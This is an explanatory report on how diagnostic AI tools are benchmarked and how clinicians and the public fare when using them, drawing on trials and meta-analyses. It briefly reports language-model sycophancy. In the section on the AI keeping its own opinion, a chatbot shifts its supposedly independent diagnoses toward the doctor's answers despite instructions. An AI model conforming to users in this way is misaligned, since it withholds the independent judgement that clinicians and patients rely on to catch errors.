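# AI diagnostic tools: benchmark accuracy and performance in collaboration

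## How diagnostic AI is tested and what changes when people join in

AI diagnostic tools are programs that take in information about a patient and return a diagnosis, a list of possible diagnoses or an estimate of how likely a disease is. Most are either image classifiers or large language models. An image classifier learns from labelled pictures, such as X-rays, to sort new ones into categories like "cancer" and "no cancer". A large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a vast body of text to generate replies to written input. Unlike a classifier, which does one job, a language model accepts any typed description of a patient and answers follow-up questions.

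Researchers test both kinds in much the same way. They assemble a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases that each have a reference diagnosis from, say, a biopsy or a panel of experts. They give the system each complete case, collect one answer, and compare it with the reference diagnosis. The system's standalone accuracy is the share of cases it gets right with no human or other system taking part. For language models, the test case is usually a vignette, a written description of a real or invented patient in which a clinician has already gathered and organized the history, examination findings and test results.

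The practice of testing diagnostic computing on cases goes back to 1959, when Ledley and Lusted proposed it. A popular source of cases since then has been the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes long, difficult case conferences about real patients. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave 143 of these to o1-preview, a language model from OpenAI. The model put the correct diagnosis first in 52% of cases and included it somewhere on its list in 78.3%. When the graders also counted diagnoses that were very close or potentially helpful, the figure rose to 97.9%. All three figures come from the same answers, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the answers were graded.

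Some statistical terms recur in this report. A rise from 50% to 60% is 10 percentage points, even though it means a fifth more correct answers. A 95% confidence interval is a range around a measured figure that allows for chance in which cases or people were sampled. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. The interval for the 78.3% above runs from 70.7% to 84.8%, and it would be wider with fewer cases. When the interval for a difference between two groups includes zero, the difference is not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could plausibly have produced it.

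### How high standalone accuracy stands

Published case conferences are tidier than ordinary hospital records, so Brodeur and colleagues also ran a test on real records. They randomly selected 76 patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and looked at each record at three moments: triage (the quick first assessment on arrival), the emergency physician's evaluation, and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each moment, two attending physicians in internal medicine and two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, listed up to five diagnoses. The paper's other tests used o1-preview instead of the full o1 model. Two other attendings graded the lists without knowing which physician or model had written them. When asked to guess, they nearly always said they couldn't tell.

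| Exact or very close diagnosis on the list | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 diagnosed 51 of 76 patients correctly, and the better physician diagnosed 42. By admission, the counts were 62 and 60. The paper reports significant differences at the first two stages, when the least information was available. Because the sample is small, o1's 67% accuracy at triage has a wide confidence interval, roughly 56% to 77% by a standard formula.

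The comparison used only text, so neither the physicians nor the AI could see or hear the patient. The physicians were two internists at one hospital, not emergency specialists, and the graders gave identical scores to only 54% of the answers they both marked. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, since decisions in an emergency department often concern triage, immediate management and disposition (what the patient should do or where the patient should go next) more than naming the disease. Brodeur said in eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that a model can get the top diagnosis right and also recommend needless tests that expose a patient to harm. No physician in the experiment used the AI. The 2024 preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, and the journal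 version removed "Superhuman" from the title.

Even so, this is a strong result on real records, and o1 is now an old model. OpenEvidence's *Systematic Review of 519 Evaluations of LLMs Used in Healthcare*, a summary of a review in *JAMA*, reports that only 5% of the evaluations, which date from 2022 to 2024, used data from actual patient care.

Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*. They classed 21 as tests of knowledge, mostly multiple-choice exam questions, 15 as tests of practice, such as conversations with patients or tasks inside an electronic record, and three as hybrids. Leading models scored 84–90% on the exams and 45–69% on the practice tests, and the review reports a gap of 39 to 45 percentage points.

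That gap deserves some suspicion because it depends on which practice score is used. Subtracting the lowest from the two ends of the exam range gives 39 to 45 points, while subtracting the highest gives 15 to 21. The scores also measure different things (correct diagnoses, completed tasks, points on a rubric) and come from models of different ages. On MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions, the review reports 78.6% for GPT-4 and 96% for o1-preview. The lowest practice score, 45.82%, comes from DiagnosisArena, a set of hard journal cases on which practising physicians averaged 20%. Gong and colleagues conclude that exam scores are misleading proxies for clinical readiness. That may well be true, but these ranges are weak evidence for it, and they themselves put low certainty on comparisons across benchmarks. They cite a better comparison in passing, in which diagnostic accuracy fell from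 82% on written vignettes to 62.7% when the model had to get its information through a dialogue with a patient.

### Three scores instead of one

Once a person uses the AI there are three quantities to compare: how well the human does alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well the two do together. To measure the effect of adding the AI, researchers often run a randomised trial, in which chance decides who works with the tool and who works without it, so that the groups should differ on average in nothing else. Many such trials never score the AI alone. They can show that a tool helps its users, and that is worth knowing, but they cannot show complementarity, the result in which a human and an AI together do better than either does alone. (Much of the literature uses the word "synergy" for the same thing.)

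*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI alone was 73% accurate. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, a large improvement but still below the AI's accuracy alone. In identifying birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, which was better than either alone.

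The separate scores of a doctor and an AI don't determine how well the doctor will score with the AI's help, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 100 cases with a yes-or-no diagnosis. A doctor alone gets 70 right, an AI alone gets 80 right, and the doctor keeps any answer on which the two agree. The two doctors below start with identical answers and differ only in which advice they accept.

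| | Cases | Doctor A ends up right | Doctor B ends up right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right at first | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Only the doctor right | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Both wrong at first | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 82 | 75 |

Doctor A achieves complementarity. Doctor B improves on 70 but would have done better by leaving the diagnoses to the AI. Either doctor could have reached 90 by always choosing correctly between their own diagnosis and the AI's when the two differed, and would have scored 60 by always choosing wrongly.

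The doctor's and the AI's correct answers could overlap more without changing their separate scores. If the AI is right on all 70 cases the doctor gets right, plus ten more, and both are wrong on the other 20, the doctor still scores 70 and the AI 80. But the pair cannot score above 80, however well the doctor chooses between their answers, because the doctor is never right when the AI is wrong.

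The pair's lead over the AI equals the number of times the doctor rightly overrules it minus the number of times they wrongly do so (7 − 5 = +2 for Doctor A, 5 − 10 = −5 for Doctor B). The pair's lead over the doctor alone equals the good advice accepted minus the bad advice accepted (15 − 3 = +12 for Doctor A, 10 − 5 = +5 for Doctor B). Complementarity requires both differences to be positive. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi prove this in general form in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026), and add a correction for cases where the final decision differs from an answer the human and AI agreed on. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that with more than two possible diagnoses, the pair may also settle on one that neither proposed at first.

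Campagner and colleagues then counted these patterns in seven clinical data sets, five of them with a simulated AI. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and decided again. Complementarity appeared in the three data sets where clinicians alone had been slightly more accurate than the AI, but not in the four where the AI had been more accurate. The researchers call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes the human habit of correcting it. Their counts fit a different explanation better, which is that clinicians in those four data sets overruled the AI too often, and mostly when it was right. On knee MRI scans, radiologists stuck to a wrong answer against correct advice 238 times and gave up a right answer for wrong advice only 21 times. The other three data sets without complementarity look similar.

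### What the pooled experiments found

Results differ between experiments, as they did for the birds and the hotels. To find the overall tendency, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Humans with AI did better than humans alone (g = 0.64, interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the better of humans alone or AI alone (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07).

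The average combines two opposite results. When humans alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46), but when the AI alone outperformed humans, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine, which is consistent with the clinical counts above.

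These experiments covered far more than medicine, many participants were students or online workers, and most of the AI was of an older kind. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2022–23 studies on their own showed no overall effect in either direction, but the loss appeared again in a later synthesis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It covered only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. Humans with AI again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of humans or AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure is based on just 171 results, because few experiments scored the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage.

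In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues object that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only 10 of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis had conditions in which participants found out whether they had been right. Results leaned positive in those conditions (g = 0.12) and negative in the others (g = −0.17), but neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no experiment varied the feedback itself. The objection is therefore fair but untested. The problem may be hard to fix in medicine, where feedback can be late or noisy, since Berger and colleagues also note that such feedback obstructs learning.

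Evidence from medicine alone is more limited. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 imaging studies. With AI, clinicians' sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) rose from 66% to 79% and their specificity (the share of healthy cases they cleared) from 82% to 87%, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. In a randomised simulation of primary care, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the odds of a correct result were 1.24 times as high for physicians with AI as for the AI alone. The interval ran from 0.45 to 3.44, so assisted physicians could have done much worse or much better than the AI.

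### Where performance can change

The evaluation–deployment gap is the difference between a system's test score and the performance people get when they use it. This gap can open or close at four points between the patient and the decision.

1. **What information reaches the AI.** The fall from 82% to 62.7% between vignette and dialogue belongs here. So does the emergency study, in which o1 gained 14 percentage points between triage and admission simply because the record had filled up.

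2. **Whether the AI holds or revises its answer.** A doctor or patient may disagree with it, and language models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with a user at the expense of a correct answer. A benchmark that takes one answer per case cannot detect this.

3. **Whether the human adopts the answer.** People may follow a machine when they had reason to reject it, which is automation bias, or they may ignore good advice. In a trial with 227 radiologists, which *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports from a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard, an AI outperformed 78% of them at reading chest X-rays, yet access to it brought no average gain because they gave its output too little weight. Physicians with GPT-4 at hand likewise showed no significant improvement in a randomised trial that Gong and colleagues cite, although GPT-4 alone did better. The AI can help or hinder here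 as well: in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) every AI was 66% accurate, and people gained more from those whose stated confidence better separated their right answers from their wrong ones.

4. **How the workflow divides the task.** In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis a human simply made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and only three experiments assigned separate parts of the job to each in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues found better joint results in 2026 where some division of labour existed, though their comparison can't show that the division was the cause. Order is another choice. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with a specially adapted chatbot, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 9.9 percentage points above those with conventional resources, and clinicians who formed their own view first scored 6.8 points above them; the difference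 between the two orders was not significant.

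## Doctors using a chatbot on written cases

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known trial of doctors using a chatbot, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, at the end of 2023. They used GPT-4, the OpenAI model then available through ChatGPT Plus, whereas more recent studies use GPT-5 and its competitors. People still cite the trial because GPT-4 alone scored far higher than the doctors who had access to it. The trial left open whether that comparison is fair and why the doctors gained so little, and later trials help answer both questions.

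### The 2023 trial

The researchers recruited 50 US physicians, mostly in internal medicine. Of these, 26 were attendings (fully trained) and 24 were residents (still in specialist training). The researchers randomly assigned 25 to have access to GPT-4 alongside their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, while the other 25 had only the usual resources. All the doctors had 60 minutes to work through up to six vignettes and were told to put quality ahead of finishing. The typical doctor completed five.

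The vignettes describe real patients and come from a set of 105 that other researchers used in a 1994 study of diagnostic software. They had never been published, so they should not have been in GPT-4's training data. The team avoided easy cases and extremely rare diseases. They also replaced telltale medical terms with plain descriptions. For example, "livedo reticularis" became a purple, red, lacy rash.

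Naming the right disease earned only a small part of the score. For each vignette, the doctors filled in a grid with three candidate diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps, such as further tests. Two physicians, who did not know which group each doctor was in, marked every grid out of 19 points.

| Part of the answer | Maximum points |
|---|---|
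| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 |
| Findings in favour of each | 6 |
| Findings against each | 6 |
| Final diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps | 2 |

Twelve of the 19 points go to listing evidence. A doctor who wrote only the correct final diagnosis would score about 11%, while one who argued well for three plausible diseases would have 79% before choosing between them. Sound reasoning about a wrong candidate could earn points too. Goh and colleagues marked this way to measure doctors' reasoning as well as their final answers, which is a sensible aim. But a score of 76% on this rubric does not mean that a doctor diagnosed 76% of the patients correctly.

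The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that this result makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a modest one. The results for the final diagnosis alone looked slightly more promising. The odds of getting it at least partly right were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4, but the confidence interval of 0.9 to 4.0 includes 1, which would mean no difference. Doctors with GPT-4 also worked slightly faster, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

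### GPT-4 on its own

In a side comparison by Goh and colleagues, a researcher gave GPT-4 the same six vignettes and questions as the doctors, ran each case three times in separate sessions, and mixed the answers in with the doctors' for blind marking. The result, which the team had not expected, was a median score of 92% for GPT-4 and an estimated lead of 16 points over the doctors without a chatbot. The interval around that estimate was wide, from 2 to 30 points.

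GPT-4's 18 answers are not a third arm of the trial. Each of the two arms contained 25 different doctors, so the scores reflect how much doctors vary. The 18 answers all came from one system, so their spread shows how much GPT-4 varies from run to run on six cases, not how well different people would do with it.

The working conditions also differed. The research team had refined its prompt (the written instructions that a user gives a language model) over several attempts, whereas the doctors had to write their own. GPT-4 was under no time pressure, while the doctors spent about nine minutes on each case and had to type every finding themselves. The rubric gives 12 of its 19 points for listing evidence, so a fast and thorough writer has an advantage that may have little to do with diagnosis. A lead of 16 percentage points is about three points on the rubric, and readers can't tell from the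 total score which part of the grid they came from.

The comparison shows that better answers were available to doctors in the GPT-4 group. A doctor who had used the researchers' prompt and copied out the reply would probably have scored higher. This does not show that GPT-4 could replace the doctor, since clinicians had already gathered the facts, as with any vignette. Goh and colleagues also warn against that conclusion.

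### Three explanations for the small benefit

Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors were poor at prompting. The doctors may also have anchored, settling on a first diagnosis and then discounting whatever contradicted it. Or they may have used the chatbot like a search engine, typing in short questions instead of pasting in the whole case. All three explanations are plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion* notes that the trial tested neither the prompting nor the anchoring explanation.

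The doctors had no training in prompting, and those who already used chatbots more than once a month seemed to benefit more from GPT-4. They scored 5 points above similar doctors in the control group (interval −7 to 16), while less frequent users scored half a point below theirs (−8 to 7). Poor prompting by the less frequent users could explain this pattern, but so could chance, because only nine doctors in the GPT-4 group were frequent users and the two intervals overlap almost completely.

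To test for anchoring, researchers need to know what the doctor thought before consulting the AI. The doctors in this trial submitted a single set of answers, with the chatbot open from the start. Some may have had the right diagnosis on the screen and passed over it, but the published results don't show how many did.

The search-engine explanation should be the easiest to check, since the researchers saved the chat transcripts. But the paper uses them only to confirm that the doctors had used the chatbot, which all 22 doctors with surviving transcripts had done, and does not report what they typed. The trial therefore supports the narrow claim that giving doctors a chatbot without training them to use it did not help them much on these cases. It gives weak support at best to any explanation of why.

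### Management decisions

A sister trial makes the prompting explanation look less complete. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* began in the same month and used the same model, but tested management, which is deciding what to do for a patient. In the paper's example, a doctor who finds a two-centimetre nodule in the upper part of a lung knows it is quite likely to be cancer, but still has to make a plan. An immediate biopsy may be best for a patient who is unlikely to come back, while repeated scans may be enough for someone with a limited life expectancy.

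In a randomized trial, 46 doctors could use GPT-4 and their usual resources, while another 46 could use only their usual resources. They had an hour for five cases, each based on a real patient and presented in stages, so the doctors had to adjust their plans as new information arrived. Experts developed the scoring rubrics through a Delphi process, giving their views over several rounds until they largely agreed.

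Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and doctors without it scored 35.7%, an estimated difference of 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7% over five runs of the five cases. The trial did not show a clear difference between doctors using GPT-4 and GPT-4 alone. The interval for that difference runs from −7.2 to 9.0, so either could have been ahead by as much as the 6.5 points doctors gained from using GPT-4.

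Part of the benefit may come from writing more. Doctors with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case, and longer answers tended to score higher. Adjusting for time reduced the advantage only to 5.4 points, but adjusting for answer length reduced it to 3.7 (interval 0.7 to 6.7). The length adjustment may go too far, because good extra ideas also make an answer longer. The rubric also gave credit for correct points without deducting any for wrong ones, which favours anyone who lists more options. The researchers checked separately for harmful advice and found little difference, with 7.7% of responses receiving ratings of severe harm with GPT-4 and 7.5% without.

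These doctors had only basic training in using chatbots, yet they scored as well as GPT-4. On the questions that tested diagnosis, they beat the control group by 12 points (interval 3 to 21). That result is hard to reconcile with the view that untrained doctors can't get useful diagnostic help from GPT-4. One possible reason for the difference between the trials is that the chatbot was less helpful on management. On the diagnostic cases, it beat the unassisted doctors by 16 points. On management, it beat them by only about 7, and that difference was not statistically significant.

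### An AI opinion before or after the doctor's

One way to help doctors who struggle to get the best out of a chatbot is to build a good prompt into the tool. Everett, Bunning and colleagues did this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), using the adapted chatbot mentioned earlier, a version of GPT-4 with standing instructions for working with a doctor. They tested it on 70 doctors in December 2024 and January 2025, with Goh and colleagues' six vignettes and 19-point rubric. A facilitator showed everyone how to copy the complete vignette into the chatbot, so nobody had to decide what to type first.

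Chance decided whether doctors worked before or after the AI. For the 43 doctors who worked first, each case went as follows.

1. The doctor reads the vignette, consults ordinary resources if needed, and fills in the grid.
2. The doctor pastes the vignette and the completed answers into the chatbot.
3. The chatbot gives its own analysis, with five diagnoses in order of likelihood and seven possible next steps. Its instructions require it to do this before it considers the doctor's answers.
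4. The chatbot produces a table of the candidate diagnoses. The table marks each one as the doctor's, the AI's or both, and sets out the evidence for and against it, so that the doctor can see where the two opinions agree and differ.
5. The doctor may question the chatbot about any of this, and then keeps or revises the original answers.

The other 27 doctors began by pasting the vignette into the chatbot and reading its analysis, then wrote their own answers. Asking for the comparison table was optional.

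Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, against 75% without AI. The trial had no separate group without AI, so the 75% comes from the answers that doctors in the AI-second group gave before using the AI. The AI-second gain therefore compares doctors with their own earlier attempts, while the AI-first gain compares two randomly assigned groups. The AI-first result is the stronger evidence, as long as the AI-second group tried as hard on their first answers as they would have without a second chance.

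The chatbot alone averaged 87% (the abstract gives 90%, which appears to be the rounded median), and neither group of doctors did better. Some doctors did worse after consulting it. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the grid that would affect a patient most directly, doctors in the AI-second group improved in 52 cases and did worse in 12. The benefit evidently didn't depend on conversation, since a third of the doctors in this group never asked the chatbot a question, yet all of them changed at least one answer after reading its analysis.

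Everett and colleagues credit the tool's design for its success where the ordinary chatbot had failed. They point out that the unassisted doctors and the AI alone scored about the same in this trial as in the earlier one. Their inference is reasonable, but nobody randomly assigned doctors to the ordinary or the adapted chatbot, and more of the doctors in the later trial used generative AI at least weekly (39%, compared with 16%). The trial also cannot separate the prompting explanation from the search-engine explanation, because the tool both supplied the prompt and required doctors to paste in the whole case.

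### Whether the AI kept its own opinion

A second opinion is most useful when it is independent of the first. The trial's facilitator saw signs in the transcripts that the chatbot's opinion was not independent, and the team investigated afterwards. They took 29 cases from each order, matched by vignette, and counted how often the AI's list contained all three diagnoses that a doctor in the AI-second group had first written down.

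When the chatbot received the doctor's answers along with the vignette, its own answers shifted towards them. Its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it received only the vignette and any overlap was coincidental. Complete overlap in the recommended next steps was also more common, at 52% compared with 24%.

*From Tool to Teammate* quotes an explicit instruction for the chatbot to complete an independent analysis before considering the physician's input, but the chatbot's answers still shifted. A language model generates its reply from all the text it has received, so the physician's input can affect the analysis even when the model is instructed to set it aside. A safer design would have the chatbot analyse the vignette first and receive the doctor's answers only in a later message.

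The check was small and unplanned, and it measured overlap rather than accuracy. The chatbot's list had room for five diagnoses, so it could include all three of the doctor's and two others. The figures therefore don't show that it dropped correct answers. A doctor's opinion can also be useful information. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions*, a trade-press article, describes a study by Lam and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which physicians' pooled opinions improved AI models' rankings of possible diagnoses. Pooling matters because several doctors are less likely to share a mistake than one is to make it. An AI that repeats a single doctor's diagnoses is less likely to catch that doctor's errors.

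In the same trial, doctors who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's opinion scored 8.9 points lower on final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it first (interval 1.1 to 16), although the difference in overall score was not significant. The lower score could be due to anchoring, meaning the doctors were reluctant to abandon their first diagnosis. It could also be due to the chatbot, whose answers drifted towards the doctors' in the same group.

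### Correct suggestions that doctors did not use

In a trial in nephrology, or kidney medicine, doctors received AI suggestions without writing prompts. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports 556 evaluations of difficult cases by 97 participants from nine countries, three-quarters of them nephrologists. Forty-four participants worked without AI. The other 53 gave up to three diagnoses, then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answers. They could not use the AI as a search engine.

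The doctors with AI had the correct disease among their three diagnoses in 57.5% of evaluations, compared with 37.2% for those without it. That is a much larger benefit than Goh and colleagues found, in a randomised comparison and with a much newer model. But the control group had no other resources to consult, while the doctors in the 2023 trial could at least use Google. Some of the gain might disappear if the control group could use a good reference work instead of relying on memory.

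GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%, almost 20 points above the doctors it was helping. Because Bentegeac and colleagues recorded what each doctor thought beforehand, they could trace part of the loss. In 178 evaluations the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctor then moved to a correct answer in 85 of them and stayed wrong in the other 93. By contrast, only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. (Judging by the group's starting accuracy, the 69 include cases in which GPT-5 agreed with the doctor, so one in 69 is not the risk that a wrong suggestion carries.)

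Poor prompting cannot explain those 93 evaluations, because the chatbot had given the doctor the correct diagnosis and the doctor did not adopt it. The doctors may have anchored on their own diagnoses, but they might also have rejected a correct suggestion because they didn't know enough about the disease to see that it fit better. The counts would be the same in either case. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to show the same AI suggestion to some doctors before they had committed to an answer and to others afterwards.

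Bentegeac and colleagues think that training in using AI might help. They cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, in which doctors who had taken a course in AI literacy scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. But the trial compared doctors with and without the model, so it doesn't measure the effect of the course. In the nephrology trial, doctors who often used language models did not benefit detectably more than those who never did, although the trial was too small to rule out a difference.

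In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI and 65% without it. In their meta-analysis, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians with AI did not consistently outperform the AI alone, but they described the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

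### A large gain without a control group

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found an even larger improvement in a study of rare bone and joint diseases, *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*. They wrote one short vignette for each of 40 diseases, based on symptom descriptions from a Chinese national registry, and tested four language models on all of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, ChatGPT-5.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each diagnosed 36 correctly (90%), and DeepSeek-V3.2 diagnosed 27. The researchers chose Claude to assist the doctors because its lists of alternative diagnoses included some of the diseases its main diagnosis had missed.

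The doctors were 27 orthopaedic physicians of intermediate rank and 15 of senior rank. They diagnosed all 40 cases by themselves, then diagnosed them again later the same day with Claude's main diagnosis, five alternatives and brief reasoning available. Only the main diagnosis counted, so these figures are shares of cases diagnosed correctly.

| | Alone | With Claude's suggestions | Claude alone |
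|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate physicians | 42% | 69% | 90% |
| Senior physicians | 59% | 83% | 90% |

This before-and-after design provides weaker evidence than a randomised comparison because other things changed between the two rounds besides the addition of Claude's suggestions. By the second round, the doctors had already read every case and had time to think about the difficult ones. They may also have put less effort into the first round if they knew a second was coming. A control group that repeated the cases without AI would have had the same advantages, and the researchers could have subtracted its improvement from the total. Li and colleagues did forbid the doctors to look anything up between rounds, which removes one alternative explanation, and they acknowledge that memory of the cases could have biased the result.

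The choice of comparison can make a large difference, and the nephrology trial allows both. Within its AI group, accuracy rose from 25.4% before the suggestion to 57.5% after it, a gain of 32 points. Compared with the randomised control group, the gain was only 20 points, because the AI group's first answers were about 12 points less accurate than the control group's answers. Perhaps doctors who expected help did not try as hard at first, in which case the 32-point figure overstates the benefit. Or perhaps the AI group had, by chance, weaker diagnosticians (its members had a median of 10 years' experience, against 15 among the controls), in which case the 20-point figure understates it. The 20-point figure is still safer, because its confidence interval accounts for chance differences between the groups, while no confidence interval could correct the 32-point figure for reduced effort on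 the first answers.

Even so, Claude's suggestions probably account for most of the orthopaedic gains, though the study can't establish exactly how much. Gains of about 25 points are too large to attribute comfortably to rereading the cases, and a doctor who has never heard of a disease is unlikely to think of it that way.

Li and colleagues also report that none of the 1,680 pairs of answers went from right to wrong. This is only partly reassuring, because Claude's main diagnosis was wrong in just four of the 40 cases, so the doctors had few opportunities to be misled. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, used a similar before-and-after design for rare blood diseases, which were harder for the AI to diagnose. The best of the seven models they tested, o1-preview, included the correct disease among ten suggestions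 in only 70% of cases. The researchers then showed suggestions from ChatGPT-o1 to 28 doctors, who diagnosed five cases each. Less experienced doctors became more accurate, but specialists did not benefit significantly. When the AI's list omitted the correct disease, the doctors often failed to improve, and some abandoned correct diagnoses.

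## Members of the public consulting a chatbot

The doctors in these trials worked from written vignettes, but a person who feels ill at home has no such summary and has to decide which symptoms to mention. They then have to judge the chatbot's reply without medical training. They also need more than the name of a disease, because they have to choose a disposition, meaning whether to wait, see a doctor or call an ambulance.

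### Conversations without real patients

Researchers first studied this problem with simulations. *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models in patient interaction tasks* (Johri and colleagues, 2025) describes CRAFT-MD, which turns vignettes into conversations. One language model plays the patient, using the vignette, and the model being tested has to ask questions to get the facts. Models tend to be less accurate when they have to gather facts this way, as in the comparison of vignettes and dialogue that Gong and colleagues cite.

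*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (Hager et al., 2024) reports a related test built from hospital records. The models had to request information from the record rather than from a patient, and the best accuracy was 54.9%, against 73% when they received everything at once. Vague descriptions of symptoms can't explain that drop, since no patient was involved in the exchange. The models either requested the wrong information or made poor use of information that arrived in pieces.

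Both tests stop at the AI's answer. In neither does a person have to read that answer and decide what to do.

### A trial with 1,298 participants

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested LLMs in conversation with real people. They recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and ran the trial between August and October 2024. They preregistered the trial, filing the design and analysis plan before collecting any data.

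Each person was randomly assigned to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot: 340 people had OpenAI's GPT-4o, 343 had Meta's Llama 3, and 314 had Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. The 301 people in the control group could use anything they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually that of the National Health Service (NHS).

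Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until all three agreed on the right disposition for each. The illnesses ranged from a common cold to a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). In one scenario, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, very severe headache while at the cinema with friends. Every scenario also included irrelevant details of the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to pick out what mattered. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers combined their lists.

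Participants worked through up to two scenarios each, until every group had produced 600 responses. They chose which of five services they needed (self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance) and named all the medical conditions they considered relevant to that choice. Their answer on conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' combined list, and wrong guesses were not penalized.

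The researchers also gave each model the complete scenarios and the same questions, 60 times per scenario, with no participant involved.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right disposition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% (93 to 96) | 64.7% (61 to 69) |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% (98 to 100) | 48.8% (45 to 53) |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% (88 to 93) | 55.5% (52 to 59) |
| Participants with a chatbot | 34.5% at most | 44.2% at most |
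| Control group | about 48% at most | no significant difference from the chatbot groups |

The intervals in the table come from applying a standard formula to 600 answers. They account for variation from run to run but not for the choice of scenarios, and a different ten scenarios might have been harder or easier.

Bean and colleagues report that the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (interval 1.45 to 2.13). At most 34.5% of the chatbot users' answers were correct, which implies that no more than about 48% of the control group's were. The control group also did better at naming the more dangerous "red flag" conditions. The chatbot users were therefore worse at naming conditions than people without a chatbot, although Bean and colleagues describe them in the abstract only as "no better".

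Participants chose the correct disposition in 43.0% of all 2,400 responses (interval 41 to 45), compared with the 20% expected from guessing. No chatbot group differed significantly from the controls. With 600 responses per group, the interval for such a difference extends almost 6 percentage points to either side of the measured value, so the trial does not rule out a small benefit or harm. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

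In a plain-language summary, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off not using chatbots. Their results support this for naming medical conditions but not for choosing where to go for care, which probably matters more to someone with a blood clot in the lung. However, participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the controls to say they would recommend chatbots to friends or family for medical purposes.

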